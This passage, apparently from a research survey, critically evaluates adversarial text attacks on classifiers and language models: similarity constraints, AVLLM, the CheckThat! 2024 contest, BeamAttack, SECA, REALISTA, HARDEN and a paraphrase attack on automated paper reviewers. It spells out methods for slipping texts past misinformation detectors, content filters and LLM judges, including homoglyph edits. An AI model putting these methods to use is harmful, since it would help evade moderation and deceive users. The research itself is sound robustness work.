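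This experiment is small, but it is better designed than the TokenConstr evaluation because workers gave fresh judgements of both versions. It also shows how the predictor can fail. A reviewer wrote that a director managed to "make chan's action sequences boring". TextFooler changed the last word to "uninspiring", with a predicted suspicion of 3.17. The constrained attack changed it to "tedium", which is ungrammatical, yet its predicted suspicion was 2.38, lower than even the original's 2.51. Three of the five workers preferred "uninspiring". As with similarity scores, a search that tries many candidates can find ones that the predictor wrongly accepts.

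### Whether adversarial text has to look natural

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* that many attackers may not care whether anyone notices the change. Tonni and colleagues summarise the argument this way: someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs readers to understand the insult, but doesn't need to hide the alteration. The argument continues a debate from image research, where Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the rules of an attack should reflect what a real attacker can do and wants to achieve. Morris and colleagues based their idea of non-suspicion on that work.

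Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on attacking chatbots also usually places no limit on how far the input may differ from the original.

The main reply is that it depends on who reads the text. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then persuade a person, and security courses teach people to look for odd wording. A fake review is useless if customers dismiss it as machine-made. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack changed names in a fake news story, producing a "Donald Hobo". The story got past the detector, but few readers would believe it.

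This reply is convincing for deception, but it doesn't answer the example of the insult. An altered insult has to remain understandable, and it does harm even if every reader notices the changed spelling. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's purpose, although they also describe unnatural texts in general as irrelevant threats. The first position is easier to defend, because an attack meant to deceive readers needs a non-suspicion constraint, while one meant only to get a message past a filter needs the message to stay clear.

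Even when no person reads the text, an automatic filter in front of the model may reject wording that is too improbable.

Another argument for natural text is that training on it may protect a model better than training on unnatural text, which is easier to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained one classifier on texts from DeepWordBug, which substitutes characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and another on texts from TextFooler. They then attacked both classifiers with PWWS, which swaps in synonyms.

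| Dataset | Accuracy under PWWS, ordinary training | After training on DeepWordBug | After training on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspelled text helped, but less than training on TextFooler's word swaps, and training on misspellings for up to four times as long didn't close the gap. The researchers conclude that unrealistic texts cannot fully replace realistic ones.

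However, the two training sets differ in the kind of change as well as in how natural they look. TextFooler and PWWS both swap words, while DeepWordBug changes letters, so the result may only mean that training works best against the same kind of change. The researchers also assumed that synonym-based attacks meet all four of Morris and colleagues' kinds of constraint, so they counted TextFooler's texts as realistic. To confirm that DeepWordBug's texts are unrealistic, they ran a spelling correction, which removed 87.4% of them but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. But in the later survey, readers judged 61.5% of TextFooler's texts to be computer-altered. A better test of the argument would train one model on clumsy word swaps and another on natural ones, with the same number of texts in each set.

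Attackers may also find that natural wording becomes easier to produce. Dyrmishi notes in *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* that the survey of 378 people predates the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may look much less suspicious than the word swaps those people judged.

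## AVLLM and CheckThat! 2024: similarity scores against human judgement

A text can look natural after its meaning has changed, as BAE's often did in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Similarity scores are meant to detect such changes. In 2024, a study of word-swap attacks and a contest on misinformation classifiers compared these scores with human judgement and found many high-scoring texts whose meaning had changed.

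### Five attacks before and after a human check

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, ran five attacks and rated how close each altered text was in meaning to its original, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). They then recalculated the success rates without the texts whose meaning had changed. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, and A2T combines counter-fitted vectors with four constraints.

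| Attack | Reported success | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder | Success after human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 95.7 | 86.1 | 45.2% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 94.7 | 86.3 | 29.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 95.3 | 85.8 | 28.8% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 96.0 | 86.5 | 17.8% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 95.1 | 86.9 | 11.7% |

Neither similarity score predicts success after the check, shown in the last column. BAE has the highest encoder similarity but the lowest success, and TextFooler has the highest BERTScore but the second-lowest success.

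Zhou and colleagues recommend using more constraints, partly because A2T did best. But PWWS, which has no constraints beyond its choice of substitutes, beat TextFooler, which has three. The source of the substitutes seems to matter at least as much as the number of constraints.

They call a text valid if it keeps its meaning, which is a stricter requirement than keeping its correct label. People in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues usually gave TextFooler's texts the original label, so many texts that fail the stricter requirement are probably still fair tests of a sentiment classifier. The paper also doesn't give the number of texts behind these figures or the rating a text needed to pass.

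### Why "worst" can pass for "best"

In one of the study's examples, a review places a film among an actor's "best screen work". A similarity score can be higher when "best" is replaced with "worst" than when it is replaced with "top", even though "worst" reverses the praise and "top" keeps it.

As with "fast" and "slow", the vectors of "best" and "worst" lie close together because the words occur in the same contexts, such as "the ___ film of the year". Suppose a vector has three coordinates, for use in rankings, use as a superlative, and positive or negative tone. If "best" is (3, 3, 1) and "worst" is (3, 3, −1), their cosine similarity is

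(9 + 9 − 1) / 19 ≈ 0.89

"Top" is not a superlative in form, so its vector might be (3, 0, 1). Its similarity to "best" is only 0.73, although it has the right tone. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates whose meanings are less clear, but the problem is the same because the words still differ in one respect that decides the label and agree in many others.

Counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart, but only the pairs on its list. TextFooler changed "This is the greatest movie ever" to "This is the worst movie ever", so "greatest" and "worst" may not be on that list. BERT and related models also learn from context, by predicting hidden words. Zhou and colleagues point out that "like" and "hate" both fit the gap in "I ___ this movie". BAE finds substitutes by filling such gaps, which helps explain its position in the table.

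BERTScore averages over words, so changing one word lowers the score less in a longer text. If the new word's best match scores 0.7 and every other word still matches perfectly, recall for a text of n words is 1 − 0.3/n, which gives 0.957 for a seven-word sentence and 0.9985 for a 200-word review. In practice, the other words' vectors would also shift a little. Sentence encoders have a similar weakness.

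Yet in some tasks the correct answer depends on a single word. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) give the example of changing a number in a passage when the question asks for the year of an event. They therefore treat label preservation and similarity as separate requirements, and argue that only people can check whether the label is preserved.

### AVLLM, a small model trained on GPT-4's ratings

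People can't rate every candidate in a search, so Zhou and colleagues trained a language model, AVLLM, to do it. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack against BERT and collected about 13,000 altered texts that had misled it. GPT-4 received each text with its original and the changed words marked, wrote a short analysis and gave a rating from 1 to 5. AVLLM is TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to produce the same kind of analysis and rating.

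The human ratings confirm that similarity scores are a poor guide to human judgement. The rank correlation between the ratings and BERTScore was 0.27 overall, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.69 on IMDB but only 0.16 on SST-2, probably because an attack on a long review may change anything from one word to fifty, and both the ratings and BERTScore fall as the changes accumulate. In a short sentence, the specific word substitution matters more.

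AVLLM can rate finished attacks and reject those below a threshold, or it can act as a hard constraint during the search. The table shows success rates against BERT with a minimum rating of 3.

| Dataset | TextFooler alone | Filtered afterwards | Constrained during search | BAE alone | Filtered afterwards | Constrained during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3% | 5.9% | 43.2% | 96.8% | 1.3% | 40.0% |
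| IMDB | 100% | 19.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 1.4% | 47.9% |
| MR | 93.9% | 16.0% | 58.0% | 96.3% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 99.5% | 17.2% | 68.8% | 98.4% | 2.2% | 82.8% |
| Yelp | 97.9% | 16.8% | 71.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 68.0% |

The gap between filtering the finished text and constraining the search is largest for BAE. An unconstrained search against a sentiment classifier tends to pick words with the opposite meaning, because they lower the score for the correct class the most, and the filter then rejects the result. By AVLLM's ratings, BAE's language model also suggested usable words, but the unconstrained search did not choose them.

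The next table compares AVLLM with older constraints on MR, with results averaged over four attacks. GPT-4 did the checking, and the share that passed is calculated from the two success rates.

| Constraint | Success | Success after GPT-4's check | Share that passed | Seconds per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| BERTScore ≥ 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
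| Sentence encoder ≥ 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
| AVLLM ≥ 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM ≥ 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

A strict encoder threshold produced about as clean a set of texts as AVLLM did with a threshold of 3, but for only 3.5% of inputs, compared with 37.8% for AVLLM. AVLLM rejects far fewer good candidates, but it takes nearly twelve times as long to run as the unmodified attacks.

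The thresholds of 0.95 may not carry over to other software. Texts from the unmodified attacks had an average BERTScore of 95.6, yet requiring a minimum of only 0.90 halved the attacks' success rate. The constraint and the reported average therefore probably use different scales.

### How far AVLLM agrees with people

The study reports that AVLLM and GPT-4 each agreed with people on 99% of texts. It counts two ratings as agreeing if they are at most one point apart, which is generous on a five-point scale. If people rated 40% of texts as 1, 25% as 2 and 20% as 3, a program that always answered 2 would be within one point of them on 85% of texts.

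Scores that differ by one point count as agreement by this measure, but the difference can change whether a text passes the filter. If a person gives a text a 2 and AVLLM gives it a 3, a threshold of 3 would reject the text on the person's score and accept it on AVLLM's. Raising the filter's threshold from 2 to 3 cuts TextFooler's success rate on MR from 50.3% to 16.0%.

Exact agreement is more informative. AVLLM gave the same rating as people for 86% of texts, and GPT-4 did for 72%. This is odd because AVLLM was trained using GPT-4, yet it agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does, and more often than it agrees with GPT-4 (66%). Zhou and colleagues credit the specialised training, but the result could also be due to chance, since the number of texts compared is unknown. The human ratings also came from five of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about.

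GPT-4 supplied the training ratings and then judged whether AVLLM had improved the attacks, so any blind spot in GPT-4's judgement would affect both the training and the evaluation. Outside raters could have shown whether this happened by judging a sample of texts from the constrained search, but the paper reports no such test.

Some of its examples suggest that the panel would have found problems. With AVLLM as a constraint, TextFooler replaced "greatest" in "greatest movie ever" with "noblest" instead of "worst", which is an improvement. BAE, however, changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing". The result is hardly English and no longer gives the same advice.

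As with attacks on similarity models, a search can find texts that its judge wrongly accepts. AVLLM makes this easier because its output is partly random, so the same text may get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next. If a search tries many poor candidates, some will pass by luck. This may be why BAE's success rate on IMDB rose from 47.9% to 57.5% when the threshold went up from 3 to 4, though the sample is also small. All the IMDB percentages for BERT fit a total of 73 reviews, so the rise amounts to seven reviews.

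The evidence is weakest for long texts. Short film-review sentences make up 79% of the rated texts, and IMDB reviews make up only 1.4% (198 texts).

### The BODEGA score

CheckThat! is a set of contests on detecting misinformation, part of the CLEF conference. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which six teams altered texts to mislead classifiers. The five tasks were biased news, propaganda, fact checking, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. Each had three target models: an older neural network, BERT, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had hardened by training it on texts generated by BERT-Attack.

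The organisers ranked the teams by the BODEGA score, which comes from Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. The three researchers saw no good way to choose a minimum similarity, since nobody knows how many words one can swap in a news article before it loses credibility. Their score has no threshold and multiplies three factors instead:

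BODEGA = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely one sentence matches another. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. A team's score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zero.

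The factors are multiplied, so a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. In the contest guidelines' example of a changed meaning, a passage about the comic-book heroine Carol Danvers precedes the claim "carol danvers is a real person", and the altered version replaces "real" with "fictional". That takes seven character edits in a text of about 310 characters, so the character similarity is 0.98.

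For fact checking, the semantic score is the average of the scores for the evidence and the claim. Suppose BLEURT gives the untouched evidence 1 and the reversed claim 0.7, for an average of 0.85. If the classifier changes its answer and the character similarity is 0.98, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.83. A faithful rewording that also changes the classifier's answer, with a semantic score of 0.95 but a fifth of the characters changed, gets 1 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The reversed claim scores higher because its spelling is closer to the original.

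Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion chose BLEURT partly because its training includes contradictions, which should help it detect negation. The averaging would weaken that benefit even if BLEURT worked perfectly. If BLEURT rated the claim zero, the semantic score would still be 0.5 and the BODEGA score 0.49. In longer texts, the semantic score is an average over all pairs of matching sentences, so one sentence with its meaning reversed counts for even less.

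A high success rate can also make up for lower similarity. On the fact-checking task against RoBERTa, the team TextTrojaners misled the classifier every time and scored 1.00 × 0.84 × 0.97 = 0.81 (0.82 in the published results, which use unrounded figures). SINAI's texts were closer to the originals on both similarity measures, but the team succeeded only half the time and scored 0.50 × 0.89 × 0.99 = 0.44.

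### The ranking and the human ratings

After the automatic ranking, the organisers had people judge 100 randomly chosen successful texts from each team, all from fact checking. One participant and one organiser compared each text with its original, with the differences highlighted. They marked each text as preserving the meaning, changing it, or making no sense, and another organiser settled disagreements. In the table, the last three columns cover only fact checking against RoBERTa. Several teams used homoglyphs, characters that look like other characters, such as "1" for "l".

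| Team | Main edits | Average BODEGA, all tasks | Success | Semantic score | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Word swaps from several attacks | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and deletions (BeamAttack) | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps from a language model | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
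| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs, word swaps | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

The human judges ranked the two teams with the highest BODEGA scores last and the two with the lowest scores first. This is partly because the BODEGA score rewards frequent success, while the judges saw only successful texts. But the semantic score on its own also did not match their judgements. It was higher for TextTrojaners than for MMU_NLP, although the judges thought MMU_NLP had preserved the meaning in 96% of its texts and TextTrojaners in 7%.

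Multiplying the success rate by the share of preserved meanings gives a rough estimate of how often each team misled the classifier without changing the message. The result is 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz, 50% for SINAI, 14% for Palöri, 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners.

The first two judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Disagreement at that level could reorder teams with similar results, but it can't explain a gap between 7% and 96%.

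The high marks for homoglyphs need some caution, because a reader who sees "1" in place of "l" still reads the intended word, so the meaning survives almost by definition. The judges didn't say whether the text looked suspicious, and Przybyła, Wu and colleagues concede that people may refuse to engage with a message full of odd letters. A classifier's owner could also convert look-alike characters back to ordinary ones first, which would undo many of SINAI's edits but none of OpenFact's word swaps.

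The sample also covers only fact checking, which the organisers chose because small changes matter so much there. They found that OpenFact had often altered times and places, and an edit as small as 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false. In a long news article that a classifier judges by its style, the same edit would not change the correct label. The 11% and 7% may therefore be too low for other tasks. However, the automatic scores provide no evidence that BeamAttack did better elsewhere. Its semantic score against RoBERTa was 0.84 in fact checking and between 0.55 and 0.72 in the other four tasks.

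### How BeamAttack lost the meaning

The TextTrojaners team later published a fuller account of its entry. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report that the judges marked 63% of its texts as changed in meaning and 30% as nonsensical, besides the 7% that kept their meaning. Nearly all of these texts (96%) came from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa model. For that target, BeamAttack works like this:

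1. Hide each word in turn and rank the words by how much this affects the classifier's score.
2. Starting with the most important word, have a masked language model suggest 80 replacements. The search may also delete the word or leave it alone.
3. Keep the 60 versions that most reduce the probability of the correct class, and go on to the next word.
4. Once at least ten versions mislead the classifier, return the one that BLEURT rates as most similar to the original.

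The method doesn't consider meaning until the last step, when all the finished texts may already have lost the original meaning. As in BAE, the language model suggests replacements without access to the original word, so they may mean the opposite. Fazla and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the 63%.

They suspect that deleting words produced many of the nonsensical texts, but their examples point at least as much to replacing words. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", which is grammatical but absurd. Rerunning the attack without deletions and rating the results would show how much deletions and replacements each contribute.

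The search also reused certain replacement words. Across all five tasks, it chose "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. The team suggests that "facts" makes a text look factual and "advertisement" makes it look commercial. If so, these replacements expose a real weakness in the classifiers, even where the resulting text is useless as a message.

BeamAttack used BLEURT to choose its final texts, and the contest used BLEURT for its semantic score, which could have inflated the entry's score. The effect was probably small, because choosing from 20 finished texts instead of 10 changed the BODEGA score by less than one point in the team's tests.

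For future versions, Fazla and colleagues propose filtering replacements by similarity, scoring the texts at every step and using large language models to suggest words. AVLLM's results with BAE support checking at every step, since BAE uses the same kind of language model. But a similarity filter would probably still accept 1991 as a replacement for 1990, because years occur in similar contexts. Fact checking needs a test of whether the two claims are equivalent, which SECA attempts for exam questions, or at least a rule against changing names, dates and numbers.

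## SECA: language models that propose and check rewordings

Changing a single digit can change the correct answer to an exam question, just as it can change the correct verdict on a claim in fact checking. *SECA* (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks; Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewordings that make a language model answer a multiple-choice question wrongly without changing the question's meaning. The attacks are meant to provoke hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. SECA replaces the similarity threshold with a test of semantic equivalence, and it uses language models both to write the rewordings and to test them.

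### Why similarity is too weak

One of the questions is "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", with the options 4, 8, 12 and 24. Changing "2p" to "3p" alters only one character, so the two questions would get a high similarity score, but the correct answer changes from 12 to 8. SECA's rewording, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", looks much less like the original but still has the answer 12. The target model wrongly chose 8, and its explanation included the faulty calculation "24/2=12/2=6/1=8".

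A better threshold would not solve this. AGBS (Adaptive Greedy Binary Search), another attack on language model prompts, adapts its similarity threshold during the search. As with the weight of GBDA's penalty, adapting can correct for scale but not for a measure that ranks candidates in the wrong order. If the incorrect "3p" version has a similarity of 0.97 and the faithful "doubling" version 0.82, any threshold that accepts the faithful version also accepts the incorrect one. An adaptive threshold also applies different standards to different texts, which makes success rates harder to compare.

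### The five conditions

SECA's checker accepts a rewording only if all of these hold:

- each question entails the other;
- the new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options;
- it leaves out nothing essential;
- it keeps the original meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

The conditions overlap, since two questions that entail each other could hardly differ in meaning. But the last condition would not be enough alone, because "What is 3 × 4?" is a different question that also has the answer 12.

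SECA's checker is a general language model given written instructions, whereas AVLLM was trained for its rating task. The checker also receives the correct answer to the original question, which makes the judgement easier.

### One round of the search

The attack aims for the wrong option to which the target model gives the highest probability. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the next token should be a letter, and a candidate's score is the log-probability of the chosen wrong letter. The search starts with three copies of the original question. Each round has four steps:

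1. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, writes three rewordings of each current candidate. Its instructions vary at random, so that it doesn't keep producing the same text.
2. The target model scores all nine rewordings. SECA keeps those that score higher than the best text so far.
3. GPT-4.1-Mini, a stronger and more expensive model, compares each of these with the original question and rejects any that fail a condition.
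4. The survivors join the three old candidates, and the three with the highest scores start the next round.

The search runs for at most 30 rounds and returns the best text. It applies its equivalence test as a hard constraint after scoring a rewording on the target model, whereas TextAttack applies constraints first. Both orders accept the same rewordings and differ only in the compute they use. Suppose one rewording in ten beats the best score, eight in ten are equivalent, and a check takes five times as much compute as a query to the target. If a query takes one unit of compute, scoring first takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 units per rewording, and checking first takes 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8.

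The proposer rewrites the current candidates, while the checker always compares with the original. If the checker were perfect, the choice of comparison wouldn't matter, because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Similarity doesn't carry over this way, and a fallible checker can let small losses add up. In one series of candidates, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" eventually became "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The answer is probably the same, but the new question drops the word "wild", which a strict reader might call essential.

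The search does not test for coherence. Liang and colleagues define whatever the proposer writes as coherent, reasoning that language models learn from human writing and normally produce fluent text. They measured perplexity under GPT-2 only after the search, and over all the attack texts joined together, so one clumsy question would hardly affect the result.

### The experiment on exam questions

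Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, covering 16 subjects. Every target model had answered all of them correctly in the original wording. Each model answered 30 times, with some randomness in its output. An attack succeeded if, at least once, the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or as misrepresenting the question.

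The table averages the published success rates over the 16 subjects. It also gives the rate for a single answer, which is closer to what an ordinary user would see.

| Target model | Original, 1 answer | Original, 30 answers | SECA, 1 answer | SECA, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 47% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 11% | 6% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
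| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |

Sampling 30 answers per question makes rare errors look common, because a model that errs on 2% of its answers has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30. This explains why the two Llama-3 models "fail" on about half of the original questions. For GPT-4o-Mini, the single-answer rate under SECA is about two thirds of the 30-answer rate, so a rewording that misleads this model tends to do so consistently. These consistent failures are more interesting, although there are fewer of them.

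Liang and colleagues suggest that subjects that rely on recalling facts are harder to attack than those that need reasoning. GPT-4o-Mini's results only partly fit this. With 30 answers, the attack success rate was 7% in international law and 46% in mathematics, but it was also 46% in clinical knowledge.

The rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used a wider vocabulary. That may be part of why they work, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of wording.

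The researchers compared SECA with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a token-level attack from research on making chatbots produce harmful content. GCG appends a string of tokens to the prompt and uses gradients to improve the string. Because GCG is slow, this comparison used subsets of 218 questions and three open models.

| Measure | Original | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
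| Success, Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Success, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| Texts that fail the equivalence check | 0% | 0% | 96–98% |
| Perplexity in excess of 60 | 1.1 | 0.3–1.1 | 308–1,255 |

GCG did worse than no attack. According to Liang and colleagues, the meaningless string it adds at the start makes the wrong letter so much less likely that the later steps never bring its probability back up. SECA's better results than GCG's therefore show little about its search. A more informative baseline would have the same proposer write equally many rewordings without guidance from the target model, then take the best one that passes the checker.

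The zero in SECA's equivalence row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same checker filtered the texts and scored them. TFAdjusted's count of added grammatical errors was likewise zero because the checker that counted the errors had already filtered the texts.

### What people thought of the checker

Two people judged a sample of question pairs independently of the checker. The published accuracy and precision figures are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. One person rejected seven of these 31 (23%) and the other rejected ten (32%). The checker never rejected a pair that either person had accepted, so all its disagreements with them inflate an attack's success rate.

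If the same share of the successful rewordings were invalid, GPT-4o-Mini's single-answer rate would fall from 18% to between 12% and 14%. This would still be far above its near-zero rate on the original questions.

*REALISTA* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a later study by largely the same group, had two people rate SECA's finished texts. One found no violations of equivalence and the other found them in about 11% of the texts, while the automatic evaluator found them in 5.5%. The published margins of error suggest that the study included only about 18 SECA texts, so 11% would be two texts. Based on the two studies, the true share of invalid texts could be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

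### Successors in 2026

SECA needs the probability of an answer letter, so it cannot attack a model that reasons at length before answering and doesn't reveal its probabilities. It also tests only the rewordings that the proposer writes. REALISTA, the attack the 2026 study is named after, addresses both limits.

For each question, a language model writes up to 100 rewordings, each guided by an adjective such as "conditional" or "concluding". An open model turns the original and each rewording into internal vectors z₀ and c₁, c₂ and so on. REALISTA then searches over mixtures of the differences:

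z = z₀ + Σ δᵢ(cᵢ − z₀), with every δᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ δᵢ ≤ ε

The limit ε is a perturbation budget. If δ is 0.5 for two rewordings and zero for the rest, z lies halfway between those two. A language model turns z back into text, and a checker tests whether this text is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, the search discards the gradient from that step.

Limiting the distance between vectors was again no substitute for checking the rewordings. When Liang and colleagues let the search move in any direction on a sample question, it returned the original question unchanged at every budget they tried up to 40, and gibberish at every budget they tried from 41 upwards.

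With 30 answers per question, REALISTA succeeded on 97.1% of questions against Llama-3-3B, compared with 79.6% for SECA in the same study. The two attacks succeeded equally often on Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini, REALISTA took its gradients from an open model and used a language model to judge the answers. The success rate rose from 4.0% to 23.6% on GPT-5-Nano and from 2.0% to 20.7% on GPT-5-Mini.

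Some of the successful rewordings printed in the paper are doubtful, though. One original question is what happens to the observed frequency of flashes as an approaching light source speeds up. The rewording asks how the flash rate would change "given the converse relationship between motion and received frequency". A reader could take "converse" to mean that the rate falls as the speed rises, and the model did answer "decrease". Another question is which compiler data structure manages information about variables, and its rewording doesn't mention variables. The first rewording arguably adds misleading information and the second omits something essential, so both would break SECA's conditions.

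Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, moved from exam questions to questions that a system answers from a supplied passage. The attacker may reword the question but not change the passage. A language model judge must find that the original question and the rewording each imply the other (two-way entailment).

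Token-level attacks generate thousands of candidates, so running this judge on each would be impractical. Sharma and colleagues instead used the cosine similarity of sentence vectors during the search and applied the entailment test only to the final text. Against open models, the adapted version of GCG succeeded on at most 27% of the questions that the model had previously answered faithfully. A version of SECA that uses the target's probabilities succeeded on 15% to 61%, depending on the model and dataset, usually with much lower perplexity.

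Another version of SECA needs only the target model's answers, which a language model scores for signs of hallucination. On passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge, it reduced GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%. The results table for commercial models gives the sample size as 100, but every accuracy in it is an even percentage, so the tests may have used only 50 questions per dataset.

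The version that uses probabilities pushes the model towards the reply "Unable to answer", and in 56% of its successful attacks the model refused, hedged or claimed to lack information. Such replies are unhelpful when the passage contains the answer, but they aren't fabricated facts. In the version that sees only answers, that share was 23%, and faulty reasoning was the most common problem.

The target models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the success rates may not apply to the leading ones.

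### Entailment checks and vector similarity

Sharma and colleagues had two annotators review 150 examples. The language model judge agreed with them at Cohen's kappas of 0.68 and 0.64 on equivalence, and 0.80 and 0.86 on hallucination. Deciding whether two questions are equivalent was apparently harder than deciding whether an answer is faithful to a passage. The equivalence values are close to the 0.74 and 0.63 for SECA's checker.

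These figures suggest that entailment judges are usable but imperfect. They don't measure any advantage over vector similarity, because the annotators reviewed only the language model's judgements. The main reasons to prefer entailment are cases like "2p" and "3p", where similarity ranks the candidates in the wrong order, and Zhou and colleagues' finding that BERTScore correlates weakly with human ratings.

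Vector similarity can still work reasonably well when a language model writes the candidates. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, reworded the abstracts of rejected research papers to get higher scores from automated reviewers. A language model proposed eight paraphrases at a time and received the scores of its previous attempts. Each paraphrase needed a BERTScore of at least 0.85 and a perplexity no more than 1.2 times that of the original. On one conference's 0–10 scale, the average score rose from 4.2 to as much as 6.4.

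Three doctoral students rated 64 of the abstracts on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (same meaning).

| Method | Same meaning (0–2) | Natural wording (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1.5–1.8 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Kaneko's attack | 1.7–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 |
| PAIR, an attack without meaning constraints | 0.5–0.7 | 1.4–1.6 |

By these ratings, the attack changed meaning no more than ordinary paraphrasing did. PAIR's texts were only slightly less natural but differed far more in meaning, which is another reason to test meaning and fluency separately.

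An average of 1.7 still allows for changes that matter. If nobody gave a zero, a rater found a partial change of meaning in 30% of the abstracts. A careful rater might give a 1 to a paraphrase that turns "improves" into "substantially improves", and an automated reviewer would have some reason to score that paraphrase higher. To settle this, the raters would need to say whether each change made the paper's claims stronger.

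### HARDEN: a fixed answer without equivalent inputs

A harder test item doesn't have to be equivalent to the original, as long as its correct answer stays the same. Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, apply this idea to financial reports, medical abstracts and contracts. Their search may add irrelevant figures or legal padding, which SECA's second condition would forbid. A changed input must pass three separate checks:

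- correctness: it still contains the evidence needed for the expected answer;
- realism: it could plausibly occur in that profession, according to a scoring guide drawn up beforehand;
- validity: it is well formed, and the benchmark's software can run it.

The target model must also get the answer right at least once in ten attempts. This removes items that have become impossible to answer, but it also removes answerable items that the model gets wrong all ten times.

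Each search runs for four generations of eleven variants and always keeps the five that are hardest for the target model. In one example, HARDEN added ceremonial "whereas" clauses to a confidentiality agreement, and the largest target model's score over ten attempts fell from 1.0 to 0.3. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3.5, accuracy fell by 16.1% on the financial questions, 36.3% on the medical ones and 15.6% on the contracts. Asking a model for one harder version, with the same checks, hardly changed accuracy on the financial questions and contracts and slightly raised it on the medical ones.

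The human validation gives these checks mixed support. Participants accepted 39 of 40 changed items, including 19 of the 20 that the correctness check had rejected. Either the check is far too strict or the participants missed real errors, and these results don't establish which. On another 21 financial items, the check matched the researchers' agreed labels about 86% of the time. The realism check matched people's judgments on 85% of the medical items but only 52% of the financial ones.

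Separate checks at least show what is wrong with an item. SECA's single yes-or-no judgment would not distinguish an item that is missing a fact from one that merely looks artificial.

### When the models share blind spots

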